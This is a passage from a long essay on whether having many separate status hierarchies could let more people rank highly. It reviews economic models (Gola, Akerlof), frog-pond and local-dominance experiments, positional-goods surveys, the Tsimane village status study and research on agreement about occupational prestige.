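Later models relax some of these restrictions. In Gola's model, people have two skills, one useful in academia and the other in finance, and each person chooses an occupation. People who are good at one tend to be good at the other. They care about their wages and their local rank, which averages zero in each occupation. Because the occupations have no fixed size, people can leave one altogether, which brings back the problem of the chess club whose lowest-ranked players kept quitting.

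Suppose academics all earn £40,000 and the worst-paid banker earns £30,000. Being last is as bad as losing £25,000 for an academic and £10,000 for a banker. The lowest-ranked academic is then effectively left with £15,000 and the lowest-ranked banker with £20,000, so nobody is willing to be the lowest-ranked academic, and academia empties in the same way. More generally, an occupation where rank matters a great deal can attract highly skilled people but will stay small.

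Gola finds that prestige can solve this problem. If people also care about the standing of their occupation, even the lowest academic shares in the esteem that the best academics bring to it, and academia can be large. This makes Kaufman's idea that membership itself confers status more plausible, because it gives the weakest member a reason to stay. But prestige in Gola's model depends on the difference in average skill between the two occupations, so academia and finance can't both have it.

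Groups may also form because people want to avoid painful comparisons. In the model of status in *Games on Endogenous Networks* (2021), people compare their spending with that of their friends. Someone who spends conspicuously makes their friends want to spend more, and is also less attractive as a friend. As concern about status grows, the network can split into separate cliques. These cliques resemble Rawls's noncomparing groups, except that people separate because they care about rank, and the members of each clique still compare themselves with one another.

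*Polycentric Status Contests* applies a similar idea to markets, using a model of rent-seeking, in which people spend resources to capture a benefit instead of creating one. The model predicts that markets tend to split the worst status contests into competing hierarchies and turn some damaging contests into more useful ones, while governments often prop up monopoly hierarchies. If that is right, many hierarchies may appear without anyone planning them, but this does not predict how many people will be satisfied with their place in them.

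*Value Formation* (Akerlof 2017) contains the model closest to the proposal for many scales. Two pupils at a school choose how much effort to put into academic work and rock music, which of the two to value, and whether to spend time together. Each wants to think well of himself and, if they spend time together, to have the other's esteem. A person gives esteem only for activities he values, according to how far someone's achievement is above or below the average.

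If Ruth and Daniel compare themselves only with each other, they can't both be above average at the same activity, so they always choose different ones. Suppose they are equally able at both activities. Ruth works at her studies and reaches a level of ½, Daniel works at his guitar and reaches the same level, and each achieves nothing at the other's activity. The average in each activity is ¼. By Ruth's values, she is ¼ above average and Daniel is ¼ below. By Daniel's values, their positions are reversed, so each looks down on the other. If making contact takes even a little effort, they avoid each other. To be admired, each must find other people who share their values.

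The outcome is different if Ruth and Daniel also compare themselves with people who achieve nothing at either activity. With enough such people, both can be above average at the same activity, value it, admire each other and become friends. This usually happens if their abilities are similar. If one is much better at academic work, the other may still prefer music. Policies that bring the two together, such as putting them in the same class, make each care more about what the other thinks. Ruth and Daniel are then more likely to value the same activity, which means fewer separate status scales.

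Both players can think well of themselves because the people in the background rank low, as outsiders did for Kaufman's villagers. The result also depends on the two-person model leaving out how those people feel, since some of them might think badly of themselves.

Akerlof also assumes that people are completely free to choose their values, so no one ends up with a negative opinion of themselves. He acknowledges that some values may be universal and built in, and suggests that this may help explain why some people have low self-esteem. If everyone has to care somewhat about being attractive, for example, pupils whom others consider plain will still judge themselves partly on their looks, even if they take up the guitar.

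### What the models take for granted

None of these models shows that people care about the ranks in them. Damiano and colleagues include a concern for rank in their formula and work out what follows for different values of *α*, but their model can't determine *α* for real people. Akerlof supports his assumptions with findings from psychology, not with his model. *Implications of the Tradeoff between Inside and Outside Social Status in Group Choice* (2020), which assumes that people want both a prestigious group and a high place within it, acknowledges that it can't explain why they care about either. Santos-Pinto and Sobel don't assume that people want rank at all.

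Frank tried to infer the desire for rank from behaviour. Friedman's *Robert Frank, Status, and Income Redistribution* explains that the standard theory predicts salaries will rise in proportion to productivity. An essay by the economist David Henderson, excerpted by Cafe Hayek (2007), describes how Frank found firms with flatter pay than this and attributed the difference to workers' concern for relative position. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. An employer may pay people similar amounts because he can't measure what each of them produces, or because he rewards length of service. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing whether workers accept less money in return for a higher rank.

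The counting arguments rest on the same assumption. With ten independent scales, 65 per cent of people are in the top tenth of at least one, but many of them may not care about the scale on which they excel. Suppose each person cares about only three of the ten, chosen independently of their talents. Then only 27 per cent are in the top tenth of a scale they care about. If people instead come to care about whatever they do best, the figure returns to 65 per cent with the same ten scales.

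## Experiments on which comparisons people care about

The best player in a weak chess club may know that he ranks far lower nationally. If knowing this spoils his pleasure in leading the club, founding more clubs will satisfy few people who know their national rank. Psychologists have tested this by telling people both their local and wider rank at once and measuring which affects them more.

### First in the worse group

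Alicke, Zell and Bloom (2010), in *Mere Categorization and the Frog‐Pond Effect*, tested 100 students in sessions of ten. Each student drew a letter from a hat, which put her in one of two groups of five. She then watched 15 video clips and judged whether the speaker in each was lying. The feedback had nothing to do with her answers. The experimenters told every student that she had judged nine clips correctly, which placed her fifth or sixth among the ten people in the room. They told some of the students in fifth place that they were also the worst in their group of five, and some of those in sixth place that they were the best in theirs. Both can be true if everyone in one group beats everyone in the other. The students then rated their performance and their skill at detecting lies from 1 to 7, with these average results:

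| | Knew only their place among ten | Also knew their place among five |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth of ten | 5.33 | 4.78 (worst of five) |
| Sixth of ten | 5.00 | 5.70 (best of five) |

Students who ranked sixth of ten but first in their group rated themselves higher than students who ranked fifth but last in theirs, even though every student knew her rank among all ten. The gap was 0.90 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

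Each average comes from only about 24 students, after the researchers excluded four who did not recall their feedback correctly. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which can detect differences only in the predicted direction. In a two-sided test, the drop from 5.33 to 4.78 would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

Splitting the ten students into two groups hardly changed how well those in the two middle places thought of themselves on average. Being best of five added 0.70 points and being worst of five took away 0.55, so the average rose by less than a tenth of a point, too little to distinguish from chance. This resembles the model of Damiano and colleagues, in which gains and losses of rank cancel out when people move between clubs. But the experiment covers only the two middle places, and the split might affect the other eight people differently.

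Alicke and his co-authors wondered how far the effect would extend, and whether someone in eighth place could think better of himself than someone in third. The British Psychological Society describes a later experiment in which some participants learned that they had done better than 85 per cent of their peers, but that their university outranked only 15 per cent of others. They rated themselves even higher than participants who were somewhat above average at a somewhat below-average university.

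### When people know both ranks

Zell and Alicke (2010) review a series of such experiments in *The Local Dominance Effect in Self-Evaluation*. When people can compare themselves both with a few others and with many, the comparison with the few affects them more, a pattern Zell and Alicke call local dominance. The review gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

In one of the experiments, participants took a verbal reasoning test and learned that they had come first or last among five people. They also learned that they stood at the 32nd or the 84th percentile of more than 1,000 students at their university. Those who came first among the five but stood at the 32nd percentile rated their ability higher than those who came last but stood at the 84th. They were also in a better mood, and mood is closer to satisfaction than self-rated ability is. Participants who heard only their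 percentile reacted to it strongly, so people understand and care about such figures when they have no other information.

The percentile still had some effect on people who knew their local rank, but only when it was flattering. They disregarded a below-average percentile, whereas coming last among five hurt regardless. This favours small communities, because the best player in a weak club may be able to ignore news that he is below average in the country. The review also describes an experiment in which people who learned that they had done worse than one other person thought better of their performance if they also heard that it was "really good" by the standard of a larger sample. A high rank in a wider group can therefore soften a local defeat.

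It is less clear that the participants wanted local rank. In another experiment, Zell and Alicke let people choose whether to learn how they compared with the others in their small group or with 1,500 earlier participants. About 80 per cent chose the larger comparison, and participants rated it as much more useful. People who get both are therefore guided by the comparison they consider less informative. The researchers asked people how good they were, so the results can't distinguish people who value local rank for its own sake from those who mistake it for a high rank in the wider world.

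The few people someone compares themselves with need not form a community. In one experiment, students learned that they had done better or worse than eight of ten people at another university, and how they compared with about 500 students at their own. The comparison with the ten strangers influenced them more. The protection a small club gives may therefore be easily lost, because its members can start comparing themselves with a few outsiders instead, as Nozick's village basketball player did with one professional.

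Rozgonjuk partly repeated the first of Zell and Alicke's 2009 experiments, using 144 female university students, and got the same pattern. The contrary evidence comes mainly from cases in which people consider one comparison at a time. In studies of recent everyday comparisons, for example, people reported that comparing themselves with people in general had affected their mood more than comparing themselves with an individual. In daily life, people often encounter comparisons separately, hearing about a colleague's promotion on Monday and reading about average salaries on Thursday. Experiments that present both together may therefore overstate how well local success protects people from the effect of a low rank in the wider group.

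### Respect from people one knows

Anderson, Kraus and colleagues (2011), in *The Local Ladder Effect*, compared two kinds of status. Socioeconomic status comes from income, education and occupation. Sociometric status is the respect and admiration a person has in face-to-face groups, such as friends or colleagues. They argued that sociometric status matters more to happiness.

In their one experiment, 228 online participants each looked at a picture of a ladder and compared themselves with the people on either its top or its bottom rung. For about half the participants, the ladder stood for respect and influence in the groups they belonged to. For the others, it stood for wealth, education and jobs. Comparison with the bottom rung was meant to make participants feel high in status, and it did on both ladders. Participants then reported their life satisfaction and current emotions.

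People who felt they ranked high in respect were happier than those who felt they ranked low, by about 0.57 standard deviations as calculated from the published test statistic. There was no such difference for wealth. However, nobody's actual rank had changed. Participants had only imagined meeting someone with no respect from anyone, or a great deal from everyone. The experiment also varied the scale and the audience together by comparing local respect with wealth. A test of Daniel's move across the river would compare rank in a small group with rank in a large one on the same scale.

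Anderson and colleagues also followed 116 business students from a month before graduation until nine months after. Those who gained standing when they moved from their class to a workplace tended to become happier, and those who lost standing tended to become less happy. This suggests that the benefit of local respect can last for months. Among 80 members of 12 student groups, respect predicted happiness, but family income relative to the rest of the group did not. *Self-Esteem as a Hierometer* similarly reports that self-esteem was more closely linked to respect among peers than to socioeconomic status.

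Much of this benefit may come from feeling accepted rather than from rank. In a survey of 315 Americans, Anderson and colleagues also asked how accepted and welcome people felt in their groups. Once they took this into account, the coefficient linking respect to happiness fell from 0.30 to 0.09, which they could not distinguish from zero. Every member of a friendly club can feel accepted, including the weakest player. But these are self-reports from a single survey, and happy people may find it easier to believe that others accept and respect them.

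The same survey bears on the counting arguments. People rated how much respect they had in each of their three most important groups, and those who reported a lot in one tended to report a lot in the others. The reliability figure that Anderson and colleagues report implies an average correlation of about 0.35 between groups, which is lower than the 0.5 in the earlier table but far from independence. Self-ratings may exaggerate the correlation, since a confident person may think everyone respects him.

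### Whether equal respect is enough

Brennan and Pettit left open how much of the desire for esteem is a desire for more esteem than others have. Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, tried to find out with 226 students in groups of five. The students rated one another's status using invented personality profiles. Each student was then falsely told that the group had rated them a 4 or a 6 out of 7, and that the others had typically received a 4 or a 6. They then answered questions about their mood, self-esteem and satisfaction with life.

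Students felt better when their own rating was high and when the others' ratings were low. Among students rated 6, those whose group members all got 4s felt better than those whose group members all got 6s, though this difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). Students in groups where everyone had a 6 felt no better than students in groups where everyone had a 4. Anderson and Hildreth took this to refute the idea that people want respect for its own sake at all.

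That conclusion is too strong. Failing to find a difference among 113 students does not rule out a modest one. The students also believed that the ratings would decide who led the next exercise, so a student with a 6 among 4s could expect to be leader, while a student in a group of equals could not. The first student may have been pleased about the prospect of leading, not about outranking anyone.

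In a second study, 715 people online chose between two imaginary groups. In the first, a participant would have a status of 5 while the others averaged 6. In the second, the others would average 4, and the participant's own status would be some number *x* between 3.33 and 5. Each participant saw only one value of *x*. If he found the two groups equally attractive, his concern for relative status was

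*γ* = ln(5 / *x*) ÷ ln(6 / 4).

*γ* is 0 for someone who cares only about how much respect he gets and 1 for someone who cares only about how it compares with what others get. When *x* was 5, 75 per cent chose the second group. When *x* was 4.08, which left them barely ahead of the others, 53 per cent still chose it. The average *γ* was 0.52, or 0.56 when the question was which group would make them happier.

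So about half of the desire for respect may be comparative, though this estimate is rough because people have no experience of respect measured to two decimal places. A quarter of participants also preferred the first group when it offered them no more respect and ranked them below everyone else. Some may have answered carelessly, and others may have wanted to be among more respected people, as in the choice between village and Rome.

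### Choosing between two worlds

Anderson and Hildreth adapted this method from research on income and possessions. In 1998 the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between a world in which they had more of a good than others and a world in which everyone had more of it but they had less than others. The more people choose the first world, the more positional economists call the good. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* reports that physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods in that survey, and holiday time was the least. In a 2005 follow-up, health and safety were among the least positional.

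Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany. One choice was between earning 3,000 euros a month while others earned 2,000, and earning 4,000 while others earned 6,000. Prices were the same in both worlds, and participants could say they had no preference. Only 32.8 per cent chose the lower income that put them ahead, the highest figure for any of the six items. The figure was 25.3 per cent for leisure and 16.4 per cent for having less debt than others. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one.

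People may have reasons other than rank for choosing the lower income, such as a belief that economic growth harms the environment. Behringer and colleagues checked for several of these. Participants who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the relative advantage for every item except debt, and this link mostly remained after the checks. The answers therefore seem to reflect a concern with relative standing.

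If most people would rather have more in absolute terms than be ahead of others, a society needs fewer high-ranking positions than the counting arguments suggested. But the largest share of people wanted to be ahead on income, a scale that many people have in common. According to a University of Vermont summary, a later survey by Solnick found that Americans want to be just ahead of their neighbours. That is easier than being the richest person in town, but two neighbours can't both be ahead of each other on the same scale.

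In the German survey, "others" meant average people in society, so participants could not say that they would accept a low income by national standards if they earned more than their colleagues. These surveys measure how much people care about relative position on different scales, but do not test whether ranking high in a small reference group would satisfy them.

### Caring less about what one does badly

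Nozick's account works best if people give less weight to the scales on which they do badly. The psychologist Abraham Tesser gave a reason they might. Noba's *Social Comparison* explains that comparing themselves with someone who is better at an activity threatens people's self-esteem when the activity is relevant to how they see themselves. They can remove the threat by ceasing to care about the activity.

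Zell and Alicke cite Tesser's work for the claim that children specialize in activities, such as the piano, at which they think they are better than their siblings, and avoid those at which they think they are worse. This resembles Akerlof's model, in which two pupils who compare themselves only with each other pursue different activities. But children may still value an activity they have given up, so a boy who leaves the piano to his sister may envy her playing for years.

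In 1989, Jennifer Crocker and Brenda Major tried to explain earlier findings that people stigmatized for traits such as obesity or a facial disfigurement do not generally have low self-esteem. Later analyses of hundreds of studies found that Black Americans had somewhat higher self-esteem on average than White Americans. Crocker and Major suggested that members of stigmatized groups may put less value on the things at which their group does badly, and that they compare themselves mainly with members of their own group.

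These two explanations correspond to the first two forms of the proposal, many scales and small communities. The averages fit either one, so they are weak evidence that anyone has changed how much they value each ability. Zell and Alicke emphasize the second because it fits their own findings. A more direct test would ask people how much they value an ability, tell some of them that they lack it, and ask again immediately and some months later. The later question is needed because people can easily say "I never cared about that anyway" just after failing.

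The experiments on local dominance give some reason to doubt that people can easily choose which rankings to care about. People ignored an unflattering percentile but could not ignore coming last in a group of five. If caring about an activity works like caring about a comparison group, people will find it hardest to stop caring about an activity when they regularly meet those who do it better.

### Whether success satisfies for long

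Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps (2020), in *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive*, concluded that having high status increases the desire for it. Someone who reaches the top of a small group might therefore start to want more status instead of being content there.

How a stronger desire for rank affects the case for many hierarchies depends on which rank the person wants. If Ruth becomes champion of her club and then cares more about remaining champion, her desire is still satisfied, though losing would hurt her more. If success makes her want to be champion of the county, her threshold or her reference group has changed, and she has joined a contest with more losers. In that case, giving everyone an initial success could leave a society with more frustrated people than before.

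The rise in happiness among the business students is evidence against the idea that success always makes people discontented. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) found that people who thought their status was high had better psychological health, while people who aspired to higher status had worse. Each link remained when the researchers controlled for the other. These are correlations, and poor psychological health may make people long for recognition. But if high status increases the desire for status, that desire may offset part of the benefit.

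Anderson, Hildreth and Howland reviewed earlier research and concluded that people prefer and select social environments that offer them higher status. This supports the assumption that Daniel would consider the weaker club across the river, but leaves open whether he would stay there once he had won.

### Believing that status is zero-sum

Having many hierarchies might reduce conflict even among people it does not satisfy, if it changed how they compete. Psychologists distinguish dominance, which is gaining rank by making others afraid, from prestige, which is gaining rank by winning others' respect and admiration. *Is Status a Zero-Sum Game?* (Andrews-Fearon and Davidai, 2022) reports ten studies with 3,372 participants, in which believing that one person can rise only if another falls made people more inclined to use dominance, but no more inclined to use prestige.

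In a town with many hierarchies, a person can gain standing in a choir without taking anyone's place at chess. People there might have less reason to see status as zero-sum, and so less reason to intimidate one another. This is a plausible extension of the result, but the studies concern people's beliefs about hierarchies, and having more hierarchies may not change those beliefs much.

The way institutions compare people seems to matter. Davidai (2023) cites evidence that people are more likely to hold zero-sum beliefs when their employer judges them by relative performance or they compare themselves with people who are better off. Chun, Sherf and Slepian (2023) add that seeing success as zero-sum makes people more hostile to one another and disrupts cooperation. An employer who ran ten contests instead of one might therefore spread the prizes more widely but still make the staff more hostile,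 because each contest would remind them that someone else has to lose.

*Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025) found across 12 studies with 2,615 participants that people consistently overestimate how much others see things as zero-sum. Ruth may expect Daniel to treat her success as his loss when he doesn't mind it. Some apparent conflicts over rank could ease if people knew one another's attitudes, even without new clubs or scales.

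### What short tasks leave out

Few people aim to excel at spotting lies on video. Zell and Alicke thought it reasonable to assume that such abilities are at least moderately important to students, but acknowledged that people might pay more attention to the wider ranking when an ability is vital to their goals. For example, a graduate student who wants a research post has good reason to find out how he compares with applicants from elsewhere, even if he is doing well in his own department.

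The students also had no say in whom they were compared with. Alicke and his co-authors note that people typically judge themselves against a group's standard when the comparison is forced on them, and less so when they choose it. Members of a chess club usually chose to join. They also know one another, see the same rivals every week and have time to get used to their ranks, whereas the students rated themselves minutes after receiving a number from a stranger. Studies of pupils in stronger and weaker schools cover longer periods, but researchers can't assign the pupils' ranks at random.

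The largest gap is that the frog-pond experiments didn't test the proposal for many scales. Each used only one task, so the experimenters couldn't see whether a student who came last at detecting lies would give more weight to another skill. The student also couldn't go somewhere where people thought of him as a king, as Friedman's nurse did after work.

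## Surveys and field studies of status in several domains

To learn whether people who rank low on one scale rank high on another, researchers need a community whose members know one another well enough to judge each other on several scales. They found one in Ton'tumsi, a village of about 300 people in lowland Bolivia. The villagers are Tsimane, who live mainly by farming, fishing and hunting, and differ little in wealth by the standards of industrial countries.

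### Whether different people lead on different scales

In a study of all 57 men in the village, von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan (2008), in *The multiple dimensions of male social status in an Amazonian society*, showed photographs of the men to 29 of them. Each rater put eight men at a time in order by who would win a fight, who gets his way in a group dispute, who has most influence when the whole community disagrees, and who is most respected. Every man received eight rankings on each measure, all from different raters. The measures had these correlations:

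| | Getting his way | Influence | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning fights | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Getting his way | | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Influence | | | 0.65 |

The average correlation is 0.53, close to the 0.5 assumed in the earlier table of winners. At that correlation, about a quarter of men would reach the top tenth on at least one of four measures, compared with 34 per cent if the measures were unrelated. So the men who led on one measure tended to do well on the others, but different men could still lead on different measures.

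Some of that room existed because men gained respect and influence in different ways. When von Rueden and colleagues compared men who were alike in other ways, good hunters and hard workers were more respected but had no more influence. Men who could read, spoke Spanish and had worked for wages had more influence but were no more respected. Their skills helped when the village dealt with loggers, officials and aid projects, though men with less schooling often resented how they steered the discussions. A good hunter who spoke little Spanish could therefore have a standing that a fluent speaker lacked.

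Men with more allies ranked higher on every measure. The number of allies a man had accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in influence and 43 per cent of the variation in respect. Allies may increase a man's influence by supporting him, or he may attract them because he already has influence. *Social hierarchies and social networks in humans* (Redhead and Power, 2022) describes a later study that followed Tsimane men over time and found that those who shared food or formed alliances became more alike in status. This suggests that allies are at least partly a cause of status, and that a man of low standing can rise through his friends.

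The correlations could be too high, because a rater who likes a man may rank him highly on everything, or too low, because having only eight rankings per man adds random error. The results also concern only men. *Status determinants, social incongruity and economic transition* notes that both main research groups that have studied Tsimane status concentrated on men. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* describes competition for status among women as less overt but equally important.

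All four measures came from one village, where the same people judge everything. In the American survey by Anderson, Kraus and colleagues, the correlation between the respect people reported in their different groups was lower, about 0.35. A lower correlation is what one would expect if separate audiences help keep status scales separate, but the American figure comes from self-reports and the Tsimane figure from neighbours' judgements.

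In industrial societies, sociologists have mostly compared education, occupation and income. The classic study, Blau and Duncan's *The American Occupational Structure* (1967), used a 1962 survey of about 20,000 men and found a correlation of 0.60 between a man's education and the status of his occupation. This figure probably overstates the link, because Duncan had built his measure of occupational status from the typical education and income of people in each occupation. Still, schooling does help people get admired jobs, and this is the kind of link between spheres that Walzer hoped a society could weaken.

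Wealth can also affect how people judge unrelated abilities. Redhead and Power report that people tend to see the rich as competent in whatever their culture values, whether or not they are. Early success can then bring more success, because observers take other people's esteem for someone as evidence of merit. People who start with a poor reputation may get little credit even when they do well, and so struggle to improve it.

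Experiments that Accominotti reviews suggest one way such beliefs begin. Researchers divided people into two arbitrary groups and gave one more of an important resource. Members of both groups came to think the richer group more competent, and carried the belief into later meetings with other members of those groups. But this happened only when people from the two groups worked together and could see the poorer defer to the richer, not when they merely knew about the difference. This gives some support to Rawls's hope that separate associations make inequality less damaging, because people in separate associations have fewer occasions to defer to each other.

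Age can also keep people from competing on the same scales. Redhead and Power suggest that relative standing may matter mainly among people of similar age, who want the same things at the same stage of life. If so, a young footballer and an old storyteller in the same village may each be near the top among the people they compare themselves with. More people could then rank highly, though they would have to give up one scale and find another as they grew older.

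### Whether people rank the scales alike

Farrell objected that even if different people lead on different scales, everyone knows which scales count for more. A Swedish study, *Social status qualifiers*, comes close to testing this. It examined what people consider important for the social status of a woman or a man, and found that the answers formed three groups, almost identical for both sexes. On average, people gave most importance to the group that included occupation, education, neighbourhood, housing, and possessions such as cars, boats and summer houses.

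This supports Farrell, because Swedes on average rank one cluster of scales above the rest, and money can buy much of what belongs to it. But an average can hide a lot of disagreement. If half the people in a town put wealth far above learning and the other half put learning slightly above wealth, wealth comes out ahead on average, though only half the town ranks it higher.

Research on occupations shows how large this problem can be. Every occupation has better and worse practitioners, so a ranking of occupations is also a ranking of pursuits in which people can excel. Lauren Valentino's *Status Lenses*, in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Status* (2022), used the General Social Survey, in which Americans placed occupations on a nine-rung ladder by social standing. She calculated how closely pairs of respondents agreed about the order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means that the two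 orders are unrelated.

Agreement was very low. Valentino's estimates imply a correlation of about 0.05 between two non-White women without degrees and with below-average incomes, and about 0.15 between two White men with degrees and above-average incomes. Race and education made the most difference. Once she accounted for race, education and income, men did not agree with each other significantly more than women did.

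Such weak agreement between individuals is compatible with a very stable average ranking. Suppose the typical correlation between two people is 0.1. If one researcher averages the ratings of *k* people and another averages those of *k* different people, the expected correlation between the two averages is

0.1 × *k* ÷ (1 + 0.1 × (*k* − 1)).

With 100 people in each sample, this comes to about 0.92. The two researchers would publish nearly the same ranking of occupations and might conclude that the country shared it, even though any two residents would hardly agree. This is a reason to distrust claims about a common ranking that rest only on averages, including the Swedish one.

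Lynn, Shi and Kiley (2024), in *Intersectional Group Agreement on the Occupational Order*, found more agreement in the same survey using a different measure. They looked at how many rungs apart two people placed each job. On their index, 0 is the agreement expected if people placed jobs at random, and 1 is perfect agreement. The groups they studied scored between about 0 and 0.5. At 0.5, two people typically placed a job about one and a half rungs apart, compared with about three under random placement.

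The index is higher when people place jobs on the same part of the ladder, even if they order those jobs differently, whereas Valentino's correlation measures only the order. That may explain some of the gap between the two results. The gap is too wide to treat either figure as the true level of agreement, but both are far from the shared understanding that Farrell described.

Lynn and colleagues also grouped respondents by race, sex and highest qualification, and compared agreement within and between the groups. Highly educated White men and highly educated White women tended to agree, both among themselves and with each other. The other groups agreed less and did not share a different ranking. One possible explanation from earlier research is that graduates follow a simple rule, counting a job as good if it requires a degree.

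This pattern is worse for the proposal than general disagreement would be. A dock worker can stand high in an alternative hierarchy only if a group of people agree that dock work deserves more respect than office work. Many people in the survey reject the graduates' ranking, but they reject it in different ways. The survey might still have missed the groups that matter most, because dock workers in one port, or members of one church, may share a ranking that disappears when a researcher combines them with everyone of the same race, sex and education. Some of the surveyed groups were also small, so the estimates of their agreement are imprecise.

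People who disagree about the order of jobs may still see large differences between them. Valentino found that Black respondents spread their ratings more widely than White respondents did, with about 20 per cent more variance after she allowed for education and income. Women's ratings had about 16 per cent more variance than men's, and each extra year of education went with nearly 3 per cent less variance. People with less power therefore tended to see a bigger gap between the best and worst jobs. She suggests that this is because others more often treat them as inferior, though she did not test this.

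Farrell could reply that people's own opinions don't matter here, because the Scrabble champion is hurt by his belief that most people admire footballers more, and he may believe this even if he and his friends don't admire footballers more themselves. Valentino acknowledges that the survey cannot separate the two, because some respondents may have reported their own view of a job and others what they thought most people would say. If the answers include many guesses about public opinion, people don't agree about public opinion either, which would weaken Farrell's claim that everyone understands the ranking. A survey that asked both questions separately would settle much of this dispute.

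Agreement is broader about what earns status in general. *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020) used ratings from 2,751 people in 14 countries of how various traits and actions affect a person's standing. Traits that made someone able and willing to benefit others raised it most reliably. This fits the Tsimane results, in which physical size best predicted winning fights but did not independently predict influence or respect.

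People can accept this principle and still rank pursuits differently, because what benefits others depends on how they live. Redhead and Power cite hunting skill among hunter-gatherers, oratory where people must coordinate their work or defence, and wealth among herders and farmers. They add that some standards may be conventions with no particular use, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on. A new pursuit probably gains admirers more easily if it benefits them. For example, the cornet player entertains the town, while Farrell's office worker, who plays an elf, helps only the other players.

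Men and women may also rank racial groups differently. Accominotti describes a study of online dating in the United States in which women tended to sort men into three tiers, with White men first, Asian and Hispanic men second, and Black men last, while men tended to rank only Black women below all others. Both rankings put Black people last, so the difference between them offers Black daters little help.

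For another study in the *Status* volume, Sandra Portocarrero and James Carter interviewed American diplomats who had won the Pickering Fellowship, a competitive award that pays for graduate study and leads to the Foreign Service. Family, friends and universities had admired them for it, but many colleagues at the State Department looked down on it, wrongly believing that it was only for minorities and that fellows did not have to pass the entrance examinations. Mentors advised fellows to be discreet about the award, and many fellows hid it. The stigma grew out of beliefs about race, but White fellows suffered from it too.

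These interviews took place within a single organization, so they can't show how common such reversals are. They do show that esteem from one group may not carry over to another, while prejudice about a person's race carries over easily. A defender of many hierarchies would want the esteem to carry over and the prejudice not to.

A shared ranking should also trouble people less if they can't see much of it. Leicht (2022), in *Inequality and the Status Window*, argues that each person directly sees only a limited part of the social hierarchy, and a smaller part when inequality is greater. As evidence, he compares how Norwegians and Americans estimated the sizes of seven income classes in a 2009 survey. Norwegians were fairly accurate, while Americans, whose incomes are much more unequal, overestimated the size of the middle classes and underestimated that of the bottom class.

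The comparison shows that Americans saw less of their own inequality. It does not show that this was because they knew a narrow range of people, since Leicht did not measure whom people knew. He also observes that unequal societies focus heavily on a few positions at the very top, such as Nobel Prizes and the leadership of large companies. An American may therefore have little idea how he compares with most of his fellow citizens and still know exactly how far he is below a billionaire, which is the effect Yudkowsky feared from the media.

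### Whether high standing goes with well-being

Schools provide the largest body of evidence about local rank outside the laboratory. *Big-Fish–Little-Pond Effect on Academic Self-Concept* (Marsh and Hau, 2003) compared pupils with the same test results in schools of different average achievement, using data on 103,558 fifteen-year-olds in 26 countries. In every country, pupils in the stronger schools rated their own academic ability lower, which psychologists call the big-fish-little-pond effect. The average standardized coefficient was −0.21, so pupils in a school one standard deviation stronger rated themselves about a fifth of a standard deviation lower.

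It agrees with the frog-pond experiments, and extends them from invented feedback about a minor skill to years of real schoolwork. It also shares their main limitation, because it measures pupils' opinions of their ability rather than their happiness. A girl at a selective school may think herself average at mathematics and still be glad to be there. Critics of the research have pointed to this pride in belonging to a good school. Such pride partly offsets the effect of comparison, so the coefficient measures only the net effect.

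These pupils were not randomly assigned to schools, so ambitious parents may both choose stronger schools and criticize their children more. A test taken on one day is also an imperfect measure of what a pupil can do. These explanations are less likely to account for the whole effect because it had the same direction in 26 countries with different ways of allocating places. Teachers may also give lower marks for the same work when the rest of the class is better. Pupils would then be responding to their marks, and a school could reduce the effect by marking to a common standard.

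If a school's average score has a linear effect on its pupils' self-ratings, moving pupils between schools cannot raise the average self-rating. Suppose two schools of equal size both have an average score of 50, and each extra point in a school's average lowers every pupil's self-rating by 0.2. The town then sends its better pupils to one school, so that the averages become 60 and 40. Self-ratings fall by 2 in the stronger school and rise by 2 in the weaker one, so pupils who are separated from stronger peers gain at the expense of those who now share a school with them. Damiano and colleagues reached the same result in their model of clubs.

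In *Money and Happiness*, Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010) used seven years of data from the British Household Panel Survey to rank each person's income among people of the same age, sex, education or region. Rank predicted life satisfaction, and once they included it, neither the amount of income nor the comparison group's average income helped predict it. People also seemed to give more weight to the number of people ranked above them than to the number below.

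Within a single comparison group, a higher income always means a higher rank, so their effects are hard to tell apart. The researchers could separate them because the same income gives different ranks in different groups, but they had to guess which groups people had in mind. Satisfied people may also earn more because they are easier to work with. The finding is still hard to reconcile with the ladder experiment of Anderson, Kraus and colleagues, in which imagining oneself high or low in wealth made no difference to happiness. A few minutes of imagination may not reproduce the effect of years on a low income. Alternatively, income rank may matter in daily life because it affects how neighbours and colleagues treat a person, which the experiment left out.

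The British result weakens the case for many scales in one respect. If people could easily give less weight to the scales on which they did badly, poorly paid people would ignore their income rank, and it would predict little. But the result is an average across thousands of people, so some may have stopped caring about money while others care a great deal.

People who belong to several groups also tend to have higher self-esteem. *Having a Lot of a Good Thing* (Jetten and colleagues, 2015) found this among schoolchildren, older adults and former residents of a homeless shelter. The number of groups that people considered important predicted their self-esteem even after controlling for their number of individual relationships. In two of the studies it also predicted later self-esteem, which makes it less likely, but doesn't rule out, that the link exists only because confident people join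 more groups.

These studies counted groups without asking where people ranked in them. Pride in the groups themselves seemed to explain the link, so the weakest player in a chess club could benefit as much as the champion. This agrees with the survey in which feeling accepted accounted for most of the connection between respect and happiness. It also resembles Kaufman's suggestion that membership gives everyone a bonus, except that nobody has to look down on outsiders to get it. An ordinary club can therefore satisfy someone who wants to feel that he belongs somewhere important, but the results provide little evidence about whether it can satisfy someone who wants to come first.

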